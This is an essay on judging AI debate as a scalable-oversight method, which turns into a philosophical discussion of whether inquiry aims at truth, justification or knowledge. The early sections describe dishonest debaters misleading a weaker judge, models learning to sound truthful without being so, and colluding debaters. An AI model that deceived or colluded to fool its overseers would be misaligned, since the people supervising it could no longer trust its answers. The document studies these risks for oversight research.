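# Correct verdicts and justified verdicts in AI debate

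## What does a debate protocol ask its judge to do?

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their work. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system. Either they argue for rival answers to a question, or one defends an answer and the other attacks it. The judge then gives a verdict on which debater or which answer wins. A developer can use the verdict as the reward when training the debaters, and a person can use it to decide what to believe.

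Debate is a method of scalable oversight, in which a weaker overseer supervises a more capable system. Developers need such methods because they now train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score or rank a model's outputs, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of output more common. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warned that if those people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful without being so. A scalable oversight protocol is meant to keep the training signal accurate even when the judge is less capable than the model.

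### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic protocol as a game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, though both may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries to make its own win as likely as possible. The debaters can be copies of a single model, so that neither is strong enough to tell lies the other cannot refute.

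The judge's instructions are in ordinary language. Irving and his co-authors wanted the judge to decide which debater gave the "most true, useful information". The judge compares what the debaters said, rather than first working out the right answer and then awarding the win to whoever holds it, so choosing a winner also selects an answer. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), a podcast interview, Irving said that the game has two results, the debater who won and the answer that debater gave.

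The 2018 paper illustrates the game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It does not stop as soon as the judge feels sure, because a judge who had forgotten about the passport might have felt sure of Bali at the outset. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, Bob should win even if Hawaii is the best of the three destinations, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alice's original answer.

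Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treated this as an empirical question, but also used an analogy with complexity theory to argue that a limited judge could in principle settle much harder questions through debate than by inspecting answers directly. They expected debate to work by narrowing the dispute. In each reply, a debater attacks the weakest part of the opponent's case, which moves the argument from a broad question the judge cannot answer to a small one the judge can.

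Later versions changed the judge's job. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran between people, the judge gave a probability for each of two answers, decided when to stop, and lost a few points for every extra round. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one role, again named Alice, solve a mathematics problem while a second, Bob, argued that the solution was wrong. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) Their judge ruled on whether Alice's final answer was correct, regardless of her reasoning. This can make judging harder, because a flawed solution may still end in the right number, and a judge who finds a flaw may have to solve the problem alone to check the answer.

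### Consultancy

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a consultant argues for one answer without an opponent and the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline. They assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time, without telling the judge when, and doubled the consultant's space so that the judge would read as much argument per round as in a debate. They wanted consultancy to imitate a worst case of training on human feedback, in which an expert may be misleading a judge who has no independent way to tell.

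This is a harsh baseline, because an assistant in ordinary use is presumably not wrong half the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore also tested open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind current chatbots.) Open consultancy is close to what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question and then presses it on the reply.

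### Two uses for a verdict

In the original plan, the judge's verdict is a training reward. Irving and colleagues noted that once training is over, the system can give its answer without a debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues followed the same plan at Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post on that experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that at deployment they would keep only Alice's first response. They do not mind if Bob lies in his critiques, as long as the pressure makes Alice's solutions correct. The person who relies on an answer therefore never sees a critique of it. A brief web search found no developer that has reported training a deployed model by debate. The nearest case it found was the Google DeepMind experiment, a research run on mathematics problems.

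Beth Barnes, a researcher who had staged trial debates between people, explained the reasoning on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. She said that a single debate between untrained systems gives no particular reason to trust the winning answer. The hope is that training on wins and losses over many debates will produce a model that gives correct answers.

The other use is as a ground for belief or action. Here a person has one answer from a model that is no longer learning, and must decide whether to accept it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) study this situation in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* and note that it has the structure of consultancy, since the user normally faces a single model. In their protocol, only checks that the user carries out count towards acceptance. The user may ask the model for clarification, and the reply may help them choose the next check,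 but it does not count as evidence. The user accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out.

A developer training a model on debate verdicts can accept some wrong ones as long as honest answers win often enough to shape the model. Someone about to act on a single verdict needs that verdict to be right, however accurate the others were.

### A worked example

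Suppose the question is the total of eight numbers: 3, 9, 4, 7, 12, 6, 5 and 8. The judge can add only two numbers at a time and will do at most three additions, but totalling the list takes seven. An honest debater gives the correct answer, 54, and a dishonest debater answers 55.

When the opponent challenges a debater's total, the debater must split the list in half and give a total for each half. The opponent picks the half it disputes, and they repeat this until the dispute is about two numbers.

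1. The dishonest debater splits 55 into 23 for the first four numbers and 32 for the last four. The judge adds 23 and 32 and gets 55, so the split is at least consistent.
2. The honest debater, who knows that the last four numbers come to 31, disputes the 32. The dishonest debater splits it into 18 for 12 and 6, and 14 for 5 and 8. The judge adds 18 and 14 and gets 32.
3. The honest debater disputes the 14. The judge adds 5 and 8, gets 13, and rules for 54.

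Because the dishonest debater's total was one too high, at every split either at least one half was also too high or the halves failed to add up to the total, which the judge would have seen. The honest debater only had to choose a half that was too high each time. The judge saves more work on longer lists. For 1,024 numbers, it would need ten additions instead of 1,023. Irving and colleagues describe a similar game for counting the prime numbers below some very large number, in which the judge does a little arithmetic along the way and tests a single number at the end.

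The judge has checked one step at the bottom, 5 + 8, and the two additions above it. She has not added 3, 9, 4 and 7, or 12 and 6. Her three additions therefore do not by themselves prove that 55 is wrong. If the first four numbers came to 24, the total would be 55, and the dishonest debater would only have split it incorrectly.

To get from the failed step to 54, the judge has to reason about the debaters. Had the first four numbers come to 24, the debater for 55 would have said so, since a truthful split would have left its opponent no error to expose. Had they come to 22, both answers would be wrong, and the debater for 55 could have avoided defeat by attacking the 54, provided that the rules let it attack as well as defend. The judge accepts the 23 and the 18 because both debaters can add, they want opposite outcomes, and neither disputed those figures. Barnes makes the same point about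 debate transcripts in general, that a reader can accept the conclusion only by assuming that the unchallenged claims were correct.

Consultancy lacks this source of information. Suppose the dishonest debater is now a consultant defending 55 alone, with the same splits, and the judge has to choose which half to examine without knowing where the error is. She has a one-in-two chance of choosing the bad half and then the same chance of choosing the bad pair, so she reaches 5 + 8 one time in four. Barnes remarked that a judge left to pick the point of dispute would be guessing, while the debaters know which mistake is real.

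A judge without an opponent's help can still catch some errors by checking at random. Zhang and colleagues describe a conference organiser who has a schedule with J requirements and checks one of them, drawn at random. If the schedule contains a conflict, the organiser finds it with a probability of at least 1/J, however persuasive the model is. This guarantee is weak when J is large, and it improves only if the organiser does more checks.

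### Correct verdicts and verified verdicts

A different judge sees the same debate and also rules for 54, but without doing any addition. She has noticed that the debater who speaks first is usually honest, and this time the first speaker said 54. This is deference, which means accepting an answer because of who gives it, without checking the reasons for it.

Both judges reached a correct verdict, meaning a verdict for the true answer, however the judge came to it. Only the judge who adds reached a verified verdict, meaning one based on checks that the judge carried out and that would probably have failed if the answer had been false. If the list had added up to 55, the debater for 55 could have split its total truthfully every time, the sum at the end of the dispute would have been correct, and the judge who adds would have had no grounds to rule for 54. The deferring judge would still have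 ruled for 54 if the first speaker had said it.

Correctness and verification can come apart in both directions, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Verified | Unverified |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The judge follows the dispute down to 5 + 8, sees that it is not 14, and rules for 54. | The judge rules for 54 because the first speaker, who is usually honest, said 54. |
| **Incorrect** | The honest debater slips and disputes the 23. Every sum the judge then checks comes out right, and she rules for 55. | The first speaker is lying this time and says 55. The judge rules for 55. |

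A verdict can be verified but incorrect because the definition says "probably". A capable opponent would normally have disputed the 32, and the check would have exposed the lie, but this time the opponent blundered. Whether a verdict is verified depends on the debaters as well as the judge. If the opponent were weak enough to blunder routinely, or if the two debaters were colluding, the same three additions would no longer amount to verification, even though the judge had done nothing differently.

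Counting correct verdicts does not show which judge checks the argument and which defers to the first speaker. If the first speaker is honest in nine debates out of ten, the deferring judge is right nine times out of ten. A judge who checks, but gets one debate in five wrong through arithmetic mistakes, is right only eight times out of ten. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a version of this difference in AI judges, some of which treated a critic's objection as a claim to verify while others treated it as testimony to summarise.

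The central question about judging debates is whether a correct verdict is enough or whether the judge must also have verified it through the exchange of challenge and defence. In a single debate, a judge who adds the numbers herself and one who defers to the first speaker may both correctly reward the debater for 54 over the debater for 55. Over many debates, however, they teach debaters different things. A false total hurts a debater's chances with the judge who adds, but not with the judge who defers if that debater speaks first. The deferring judge's accuracy depends on first speakers being honest, and her verdicts do nothing to keep them honest.

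## Does an inquiry succeed once it has the right answer?

The judge who ruled for 54 because the first speaker is usually honest had the right answer. Whether that was all she needed depends on what people aim for when they try to answer a question. Kelp (2021), in *Theory of Inquiry*, starts from the idea that someone who inquires into whether something is so aims to settle the question. He expects most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justification, to accept this, but they disagree about what it takes to settle a question. The main candidates are a true belief, a justified belief and knowledge. Others propose the more modest aim of improving one's epistemic position, meaning how well placed one is to answer.

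Two cases separate these accounts. In one, a traveller guesses that it is 3.15, feels sure of it, and happens to be right. In the other, she reads 3.15 off a station clock that had always kept good time but, without her knowing, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but she is right only by luck. Philosophers call cases like the stopped clock Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, whose 1963 paper convinced most of them that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

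### Truth, justification or knowledge

According to veritism, inquiry aims at true belief, so both travellers succeeded. The best argument for veritism is that it explains why we value everything else in inquiry. Marian David, whom Kelp quotes, holds that when we call a belief justified, we are judging it by the goal of believing truths and avoiding errors. For example, a detective should prefer fingerprints to horoscopes because fingerprints lead to the culprit more often. The usual objection is that someone who believes a truth through wishful thinking seems to have failed as an inquirer, yet veritism counts them as successful.

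If the aim is justified belief, the guesser failed and the traveller with the stopped clock succeeded. She would also have succeeded if the clock had stopped an hour later and given her the wrong time. Donald Davidson's argument against truth as a goal makes this easier to accept. He pointed out that nothing about true beliefs distinguishes them from false ones, so we never know for certain which of our beliefs are true, however long we test and compare them. He saw no point in calling something a goal if we cannot recognise when we have reached it.

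Kelp replies that Davidson's standard would rule out ordinary goals too. A person can aim to complete a marathon, even though a runner cannot be certain of having done so, because someone may have measured the course wrongly. If the standard is only that we can sometimes know we have reached the goal, truth meets it. Kelp says he can come to know that Fermat's last theorem is true by asking a colleague in the mathematics department.

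On the knowledge account, which Kelp defends, both travellers failed. He supports it with a story about a prize for settling a mathematical conjecture. One mathematician submits a proof that experts have approved, but it contains a subtle error. Later, another mathematician submits a sound proof. The conjecture is true, so the first mathematician had a justified true belief before anyone else, but the prize should go to the second. Kelp concludes that the first had not settled the question.

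David objects that knowledge cannot be the goal in a theory that explains knowledge partly through justification. If a belief is justified because it serves the goal, and the goal is knowledge, the explanation is circular. Kelp accepts that the two ideas are incompatible, but he keeps knowledge as the goal and gives up explaining it through justification. He says nobody has shown that knowledge can be broken down into justification and other parts, and that attempts have kept failing since Gettier.

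### The commitment argument

Kelp's commitment argument concerns what an inquirer is still obliged to do after reaching a true and well-supported answer. A man hires a private detective to find out whether someone in his family murdered his wife. The man's uncle, who had a strong motive, signs a credible confession. The detective concludes that someone in the family did it and flies to the Caribbean for the rest of the month. In fact the uncle has a watertight alibi and confessed to protect the real killer, a cousin, so the detective was right that the murderer was in the family.

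1. Anyone who reaches the aim of an activity is released, at that moment, from all commitments to reaching it.
2. The detective has a justified true belief that someone in the family is the murderer.
3. If inquiry aimed at true belief or at justified belief, the detective would have reached its aim and would have no remaining commitment to find out.
4. The detective does have a remaining commitment. The client may excuse him for having stopped, but can still send him back to work under the original contract.
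5. Inquiry therefore aims at neither true belief nor justified belief.

The detective did not know that the murderer was in the family, because his evidence was a false confession. The knowledge account therefore agrees with step 4. But the case supports that account only by eliminating two rivals. Any other aim the detective missed would fit the case equally well, including a more demanding one, such as being able to prove the answer to the client.

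Hu (2023) answers another version of Kelp's case in *A defense of the veritist account of the goal of inquiry*. A buyer hires a geologist for two weeks to find out whether a mine still contains diamonds. After a day's work, the geologist tests a sample, finds diamonds, and goes home. But the seller planted those stones, which are fakes that no available test can detect. The mine does contain real diamonds, in a hidden corner. The buyer hears about the fakes and wants the geologist back at work.

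Hu then changes the story so that the stones are real. The seller has discovered that the mine is richer than he thought, no longer wants to sell, and has invented the news about fakes to put buyers off. In this version, the geologist knows that there are diamonds, but it still seems reasonable for the buyer, who has heard the news, to send the geologist back. If step 1 is true, then knowledge is not the aim of inquiry either.

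According to Hu, the obligation comes from the contract. The buyer is paying for evidence good enough to convince him, the false news has undermined the evidence he has, and thirteen days remain. A defender of Kelp might say that the geologist owes further work only after hearing the news, when she no longer knows. Hu answers that she is working for the buyer, and her knowledge alone does not give him adequate evidence. If she had learned of the diamonds from a local resident and never tested a stone, he could still ask her for more evidence. Hu concludes that step 1 is false, because someone can reach the aim of an inquiry and still be obliged to continue it.

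That conclusion is too strong. Step 1 releases a person only from commitments to reaching the aim, so the person could still have a separate duty to convince the client. But this defence of step 1 weakens the larger argument, because the detective's unfinished duty may also be a duty to the client, in which case it isn't evidence about the aim of inquiry. The prize story has the same problem, since a prize committee presumably wants a valid proof, whatever the mathematician knows. The stories do support the claim that someone who inquires for another person often owes that person good evidence as well as an answer.

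In Kelp's argument from progress, a prison guard is trying to find out whether any inmate has drugs. He finds white powder in one cell, the occupant confesses, and the guard concludes that the answer is yes. He later discovers that the powder is harmless and the confession false, but that a different inmate does have drugs. Kelp says that this discovery is progress and that nobody can make progress towards an aim they have already reached, so the guard's earlier justified true belief was not the aim.

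Hu replies that someone who asks whether an inmate has drugs is usually also asking what evidence there is and whether it is good enough. The guard made progress by replacing a false belief about his evidence with a true one. Likewise, the wishful thinker wrongly treats a wish as evidence, and the traveller wrongly thinks the clock is working, so each has partly failed. This reply keeps truth as the aim, but only by widening the question, and Hu no longer claims that a right answer to the original question is always enough.

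### Reasons to continue after knowing

Another problem for the knowledge account is that people often seem to have reason to keep inquiring after they know the answer. In Beddor's *Inquiry Beyond Knowledge*, a student named Tess knows that the Western Roman Empire fell in 476 but is not completely certain of the date. Just before a test, her teacher says that the date will come up and gives the class five minutes to look at their books. Beddor thinks that Tess has a reason to check. In a preliminary online survey, 90 of 100 people chose the answer that she should check over the answer that there was no point because she already knew. The survey is weak evidence about the aim of inquiry, because Tess also wants a good mark.

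Beddor's other argument relies on a proposal about the aim of inquiry rather than on anyone's reaction to the case. The proposal is that inquiry aims to make our degrees of confidence as valuable as possible, and accuracy is part of what makes them valuable to an inquirer. Suppose Tess is 96% confident of the correct date. She would be more accurate at 99%, so if Beddor is right, she has not yet reached the aim of inquiry, even though she knows the date.

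If the aim of inquiry were knowledge, people who already knew something would seem entitled to refuse new evidence about it. Brown points out in *Knowledge, inquiry and dogmatism* that they would have nothing left to gain from such evidence, and that they might lose their knowledge if it were misleading.

Archer (2021), in *The Aim of Inquiry*, concludes that inquiry aims at improving one's epistemic standing on the question, rather than at knowledge or justified belief. He also rejects Dennis Whitcomb's rule that people should not inquire into what they already know, and Jane Friedman's rule that they should not inquire once they believe a complete answer. If Archer is right, Tess is inquiring in the ordinary way when she opens her book, and the guard achieves something by exposing a false confession even though he still has no answer.

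This account explains why further inquiry can be worthwhile better than it explains when an inquiry is complete. The guard improves his epistemic position by clearing one inmate out of a hundred, but he has hardly settled whether anyone in the prison has drugs. The account also needs a way to rank epistemic positions before we can use it to judge how well the two travellers did. The one who consulted a normally reliable clock probably gained something that the guesser did not.

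### Plato on stability

In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates imagines a man who has never been to Larisa but has a correct opinion about the way there. He says this man will guide others just as well as a man who knows the road. Meno suggests that the man with knowledge will always find the way, while the man with a correct opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates replies that anyone whose opinion is always correct will always be right, and Meno wonders why people value knowledge more than correct opinion.

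Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend would run away unless their owner fastened them. True opinions are as useful as knowledge while they last, but they tend to escape until we tie them down by working out why they are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives the example of a road to Larisa that at first seems to lead in the wrong direction. A traveller who merely has a correct opinion may lose confidence and turn back, while one who knows the way is more likely to keep going.

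Here, the reasons behind the opinion make it stable. Someone can acquire those reasons without arguing with anyone, and an argument can make a person who has no good reply give up a true opinion. A challenge therefore mainly tests whether someone has already tied an opinion down. Stability is worth having only if it comes from good reasons, since a stubborn person's false opinions are stable too.

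### Mill on uncontested truths

John Stuart Mill made a stronger case for debate in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people who never hear a true opinion challenged will hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth". They cannot answer even superficial objections, and since they do not know the other side's arguments, they have no ground for preferring their own. Mill wanted people to invent opponents for any important truth that had none, and to give them the best arguments available.

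He allowed an exception for mathematics, where he thought all the argument is on one side. A student of geometry can learn the proofs without hearing anyone deny the theorems. On most other subjects, he thought, people have to weigh conflicting reasons, and much of the case for an opinion consists of showing why its rivals are wrong.

Mill also thought that uncontested opinions lose their meaning. His main example was Christians who sincerely profess that the poor are blessed and that they should love their neighbours as themselves, but seldom act on these doctrines. He thought that a creed is best understood while its followers are still fighting for it. Mill supported this psychological and historical claim with examples rather than systematic evidence. People can also learn stock replies to objections as mechanically as they learn a creed.

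Mill assumes in both of these arguments that the opinion is already true, so neither shows that a contested opinion is more likely to be true. He argues for that separately, on the grounds that people correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, so the freedom to contradict an opinion is what justifies us in acting on it. Even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it. Mill thinks that surviving criticism is the best support fallible people can have for an opinion, though it does not make the opinion certain.

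This last argument matters most to someone who wants to know whether an answer is correct. It works only if critics are more likely to defeat false opinions than true ones. It does not require every believer to take part. Mill considered the reply that ordinary people could leave difficult objections to experts. He answered that somebody must still be free to raise the objections, or the experts could not show that they had answered them.

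### The swamping problem

A veritist can accept much of what Plato and Mill say. Reasons help us keep true beliefs, and criticism helps us get rid of false ones, so both are useful as means to truth. But if justification is valuable only because it leads to true beliefs, it seems to add nothing to a belief that is already true. Philosophers call this the swamping problem.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Linda Zagzebski's coffee analogy to illustrate the question of whether a reliable method adds value to a true belief. A good cup of coffee from a reliable machine is no better than an equally good cup from an unreliable one. In the same way, a true belief from a reliable source seems no better than one from a lucky guess, because the value of the truth "swamps" the value of the method.

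*In Defence of Swamping* (Dutant 2013) presents the problem as a conflict between the claim that knowledge has more epistemic value than mere true belief and the claim that, strictly put, all epistemic value consists in truth or in being a means to it. Most philosophers who have tried to solve the problem reject the claim about truth. Dutant keeps it and denies that knowledge is more valuable, as he also did in *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge* (2012). He thinks people confuse a belief's value with its expected value.

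Suppose a true belief is worth 1 and a false belief is worth 0. A belief from a clock that is right nine times out of ten has an expected value of 0.9, while a belief from a clock that is right half the time has an expected value of 0.5, so anyone who wants the time should consult the first clock. But if both clocks happen to be right, both beliefs are worth 1.

J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis argue that the reasoning behind the swamping problem implies that justification never makes any belief better, which they find unacceptable. If justification adds nothing to a true belief because the belief is already true, it should also add nothing to a false belief, because there is no truth for it to help secure. Dutant replies that their objections fail and the problem stands.

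Others look for value beyond the truth of a single belief. Reliably formed beliefs may bring practical benefits, as Plato's traveller found. Some philosophers also compare knowledge with an archer's success. They argue that hitting the target through skill is an achievement, and that achievements, unlike lucky hits, are worth having for their own sake.

The swamping problem gives an inquirer no reason to stop checking, because it arises only once we take her belief to be true. While she is still deciding what to believe, she doesn't know which answer is true, so she has good reason to choose the more reliable method, even if Dutant is right about its value. Veritism does deny that checking has any value beyond making this answer or later ones more likely to be true.

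### Having, knowing and defending an answer

Having the right answer, knowing it and being able to defend it are three different things. Someone who guesses that Fermat's last theorem is true has the right answer. Kelp, after asking his colleague, also knows that it is true. A mathematician who has mastered the proof could also reply to a critic who claimed to have found a gap in it, which Kelp could not do unless he had studied the proof.

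Jennifer Lackey gives a similar example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. A visitor arriving in Chicago asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower and gets correct directions. Most people would say she now knows the way, although the credit belongs mainly to the passer-by. If another stranger insisted that the tower was in the opposite direction, she could say little except that someone had told her otherwise.

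People can also defend an answer without knowing it. Before the uncle's alibi came out, the detective had the correct answer and could have met most challenges to it by producing a signed confession and pointing to a strong motive, but he did not know that it was correct.

Kelp and the visitor to Chicago seem to know things that they cannot defend. So even if inquiry aims at knowledge, it does not follow that inquirers must be able to defend their answers. That would follow only if a belief had to be defensible against challenges to be justified at all.

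## Must a justified answer be one that can be defended when challenged?

In *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, William Alston distinguishes being justified, which is a state a believer is in, from justifying, which is an activity in which the believer does something to show that her belief is true or that she is justified in holding it. He thought philosophers often confused the two. In his example, someone who sees milk on a table is justified in believing it is there, though she has not argued for anything. Most perceptual knowledge involves no such activity, so if only people who had argued for their beliefs were justified, knowledge could not require justification.

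He also thought that a belief could be justified even if the believer could not justify it. The philosopher Robert Audi, who agreed, compared such a believer to a little child who has a good character but could not defend it against criticism.

An answer has dialectical justification if someone has defended it with reasons against challenges, or could do so. Alston denied that a justified belief needs dialectical justification. The milk example shows only that a person can be justified in a belief without having argued for it. She might still need to be able to argue for it, and in this example she could. If someone asked why she thought there was milk on the table, she could say that she saw it. It is harder to decide whether a belief can be justified when the believer could offer nothing in its favour, even given time to think.

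### Leite's argument

Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, argues that for adult human beings, to be justified in a belief is to be able to justify it. He describes a man who insists on a surprising claim, gives reasons that plainly do not support it, and has no reply when someone points this out. Continuing to insist would be dogmatic, and the man should find better reasons or give up the claim.

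A supporter of Alston could say that the conversation merely revealed that the man had never been justified. Leite calls the view behind this reply the Spectatorial Conception, because it treats justification as something people discover rather than bring about. His argument against it concerns what it takes to hold a belief for a reason.

1. Having good evidence is not enough to make a person justified, since she might ignore the evidence and believe out of wishful thinking. She must base her belief on the evidence.
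2. According to Alston, the basis of a belief is whatever input produced it. A person who states her reasons is therefore reporting on her own psychology, and may be mistaken.
3. If that were all she was doing, she could shrug off a decisive criticism of her reasons. She could say that they might not be what her belief is really based on, so it might be justified anyway.
4. People do not accept this excuse. Someone who sincerely gives her reasons commits herself to them, and if they fail she owes either better reasons or a change of mind.
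5. The basis of a belief therefore depends partly on the person's commitments. Someone who holds a belief for a reason must be able to acknowledge that reason, unless something like exhaustion or forgetfulness prevents her.

Leite says successfully justifying a belief is more like achieving checkmate than reporting that one has won. When a person answers a challenge, she can make certain facts her reasons for the first time, and so establish her right to the belief.

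This requirement is less demanding than it sounds. A mechanic who cannot explain what is wrong with a car can defend his diagnosis by tapping the fuel pump and telling the owner to listen. Leite also accepts "I see that it is so" as an adequate reason in many settings, which covers the milk example. Similarly, Kelp could probably defend his belief in Fermat's last theorem by citing his colleague, and the visitor to Chicago could cite the passer-by, at least until another stranger contradicted him.

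Step 4 is plausible, but step 5 does not clearly follow from it. A person may have to answer for the reasons she gives even if something else produced her belief. Leite himself says that people who rationalise can be sincere but wrong about their reasons, because the reasons they give do not explain why they hold the belief. A defender of Alston might add that thinking about our reasons usually changes what sustains our beliefs. Leite replies that causal control is not enough, since a hypnotist could control his victims' beliefs perfectly without those beliefs being his own.

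Even if step 5 is right, it covers only beliefs that people hold for particular reasons. Leite thinks many beliefs are not held for particular reasons, including his own belief that he lives in the United States. He extends the requirement to them because we expect adults to be able to say something in defence of their justified beliefs, and because he sees no good motive for making an exception. This is weaker support than he has for the rest of his view. Robert Brandom and Michael Williams, who also give the exchange of reasons a central place, hold that someone can be justified in believing something without being able to justify it.

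Leite's account also implies that dogs and very young children do not have justified beliefs. He does not call their beliefs unjustified either, because he thinks neither term applies to them. When his 18-month-old son mistook aeroplanes for geese, the boy had no obligation to give reasons or change his mind. Leite would call a dog's belief "justified" in another sense if it responds to good evidence, and he says we might rely on a dog as we rely on an instrument. Someone who only wants correct answers could therefore use a reliable source that cannot defend its answers.

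### Running out of reasons

In *Justification, Justifying, and Leite's Localism*, Perrine argues that Leite's account leads to a regress. Leite holds that a person must be able to give a good reason for any justified belief, that she must be justified in believing that reason too, and that she must not argue in a circle. Perrine imagines Selina, who has just three beliefs, each of which supports the other two. She bases the first on the second and the second on the third. She then needs a reason for the third, but she can offer only the first two, which already depend on it. Giving her ten beliefs instead of three would only postpone the problem.

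Leite tried to prevent this regress by pointing out that a person who can defend each of her beliefs need not be able to defend them all at once, or have based them on anything yet. Perrine accepts that this works for someone who has never sorted out her reasons. But most adults could spend an afternoon basing one belief on another, and it would be odd if they lost their justification by doing so.

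As Perrine explains Leite's later work, Selina has another way to defend her third belief. She can say that there is no reason to doubt it, defend that claim by saying that there is no reason to doubt it either, and continue indefinitely. But a challenger would learn very little from any reply after the first. Leite can therefore avoid the regress only by counting these nearly empty replies as a defence. Perrine's objection weakens the claim that people must be able to defend every justified belief, but not the more modest claim that people who offer reasons are answerable for them.

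### Two views of the dialectical regress

A similar regress can arise in any argument in which one person can keep asking why. Sextus Empiricus, an ancient Greek sceptic, thought that the person answering can only stop at a claim she has not supported, go on giving reasons forever, or argue in a circle. He concluded that there seems to be no way to justify anything.

Leite illustrates the problem with a conversation that Perrine quotes. A woman tells her spouse that her sister is unhappy with her job. The spouse asks why she thinks so, and she replies that her mother just told her on the phone. The spouse then asks, "Why do you think it was your mother?" Leite finds the first question reasonable and the second ridiculous.

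Dialectical foundationalists can explain why, since they hold that some claims need no defence until the challenger gives a reason for doubt. Rescorla (2009), in *Epistemic and dialectical regress*, counts Jonathan Adler, Brandom, Leite and Williams among them. On their view, the woman may ignore the second question because it gives no such reason. If her spouse had said that her mother was on a flight at the time, she would have to respond. The burden of proof, which is the duty to support a claim or withdraw it, would then have passed to her.

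Rescorla defends dialectical egalitarianism, the view that speakers must defend any claim they assert when someone challenges it. On this view, the woman must answer the second question or withdraw her claim. She could say that she recognised her mother's voice, but her spouse could challenge that too, and the questions never have to stop.

Foundationalists must say which claims need no further defence. The usual candidates include reports of what the speaker feels or sees, facts that everyone knows, and simple truths of logic and arithmetic. Leite proposes a general test, under which a claim needs no further defence if the speaker correctly and responsibly believes there is no reason to doubt it.

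Perrine replies that this test exempts too much. Suppose a man has studied his state's tax law carefully and correctly concludes that houses built between 1962 and 1975 do not qualify for a certain tax break. He tells a friend who is filing a tax return. There is no reason to doubt what he says, so he passes Leite's test, but his friend can reasonably ask how he knows. Leite could say that the friend blamelessly breaks a rule of conversation. Perrine rejects this too, because the question is proper.

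Perrine is right about this case. Leite's test depends on how well placed the speaker is, but the friend cannot see how carefully the speaker studied the law. The woman's spouse probably already assumes that she can recognise her own mother on the phone. Whether a question is reasonable seems to depend at least partly on what the listener already has reason to accept.

### Why Rescorla thinks the regress is harmless

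Rescorla accepts that a determined challenger can keep an argument going forever, but this does not worry him, because speakers have to defend only the claims that someone challenges, and few people challenge everything. He thinks those who do show only that some people cannot be reasoned with.

Like Alston, Rescorla also distinguishes the activity of justifying a belief from the state of being justified in holding it. He is an egalitarian about what speakers owe each other in an argument but a foundationalist about justified belief, so he thinks that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. If the woman's spouse never stops asking questions, she may be unable to establish that her sister is unhappy, but she can still be justified in believing it.

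This means that someone can be right, and justified, while temporarily losing an argument. *Assertions Only?* (Bronner, 2013) quotes a story Rescorla tells about the pianist Edward Steuermann. After a concert, a man told Steuermann that he had written an essay proving that nobody could play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann said that he did, and the man accused him of lying. Rescorla agrees that the man is absurd, but thinks that Steuermann now has the burden of showing that he can.

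Bronner points out that Steuermann could sit down and play. Bronner thinks a person can defend an assertion by showing something, whereas both sides in the dispute usually assume that the only defense is another assertion, which the challenger can then question. If Bronner says that his pocket watch is broken and someone asks why they should believe him, he can take it out and show them. They cannot ask him to prove that the watch is true, because a watch cannot be true or false.

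Bronner admits that this solution clearly applies only to claims that the senses can support, and that a challenger can still ask why the thing on display is relevant. An argument about relevance could go on forever even if an argument about the state of the watch could not.

Peter Klein instead concludes from the regress that only infinitists, who think that justification requires an endless supply of further reasons, can make a questioned claim more credible without being dogmatic. In *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism*, Turri replies that foundationalists can do this equally well.

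### Who has to answer an objection?

Rhode (2017), in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, thinks the main arguments in this dispute beg the question. Foundationalists say it would be absurd to demand a defence of 1 − 1 = 0, but egalitarians deny this. Egalitarians call it dogmatic to refuse a defence, which foundationalists think is sometimes allowed. Rhode therefore proposes that philosophers choose whichever rule best serves their purpose in arguing.

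To find out what that purpose is, Rhode classified 110 articles from 22 leading philosophy journals. In 105 of them the main aim was to persuade an opponent, and in three it was to establish whether a hypothesis was true. These figures are uncertain because they depended on Rhode's own judgement, and the only check was to repeat the classification for a fifth of the articles. But Rhode's advice does not depend much on them. When someone has just questioned a claim, supporting it will usually do more to persuade them than saying that it needs no support. This advice applies only to persuasion, and persuading an opponent does not show that a claim is true.

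A related dispute is whether speakers must answer objections they already know to be weak. Ralph Johnson, who studies argumentation, holds that an argument is incomplete until the arguer has replied to the standard objections. Adler thinks this requires too much, since people have limited time and may dismiss an objection if they have good reason to think it fails. Trudy Govier adds that each reply is itself an argument, so the arguer would have to answer objections to it too, and would never finish.

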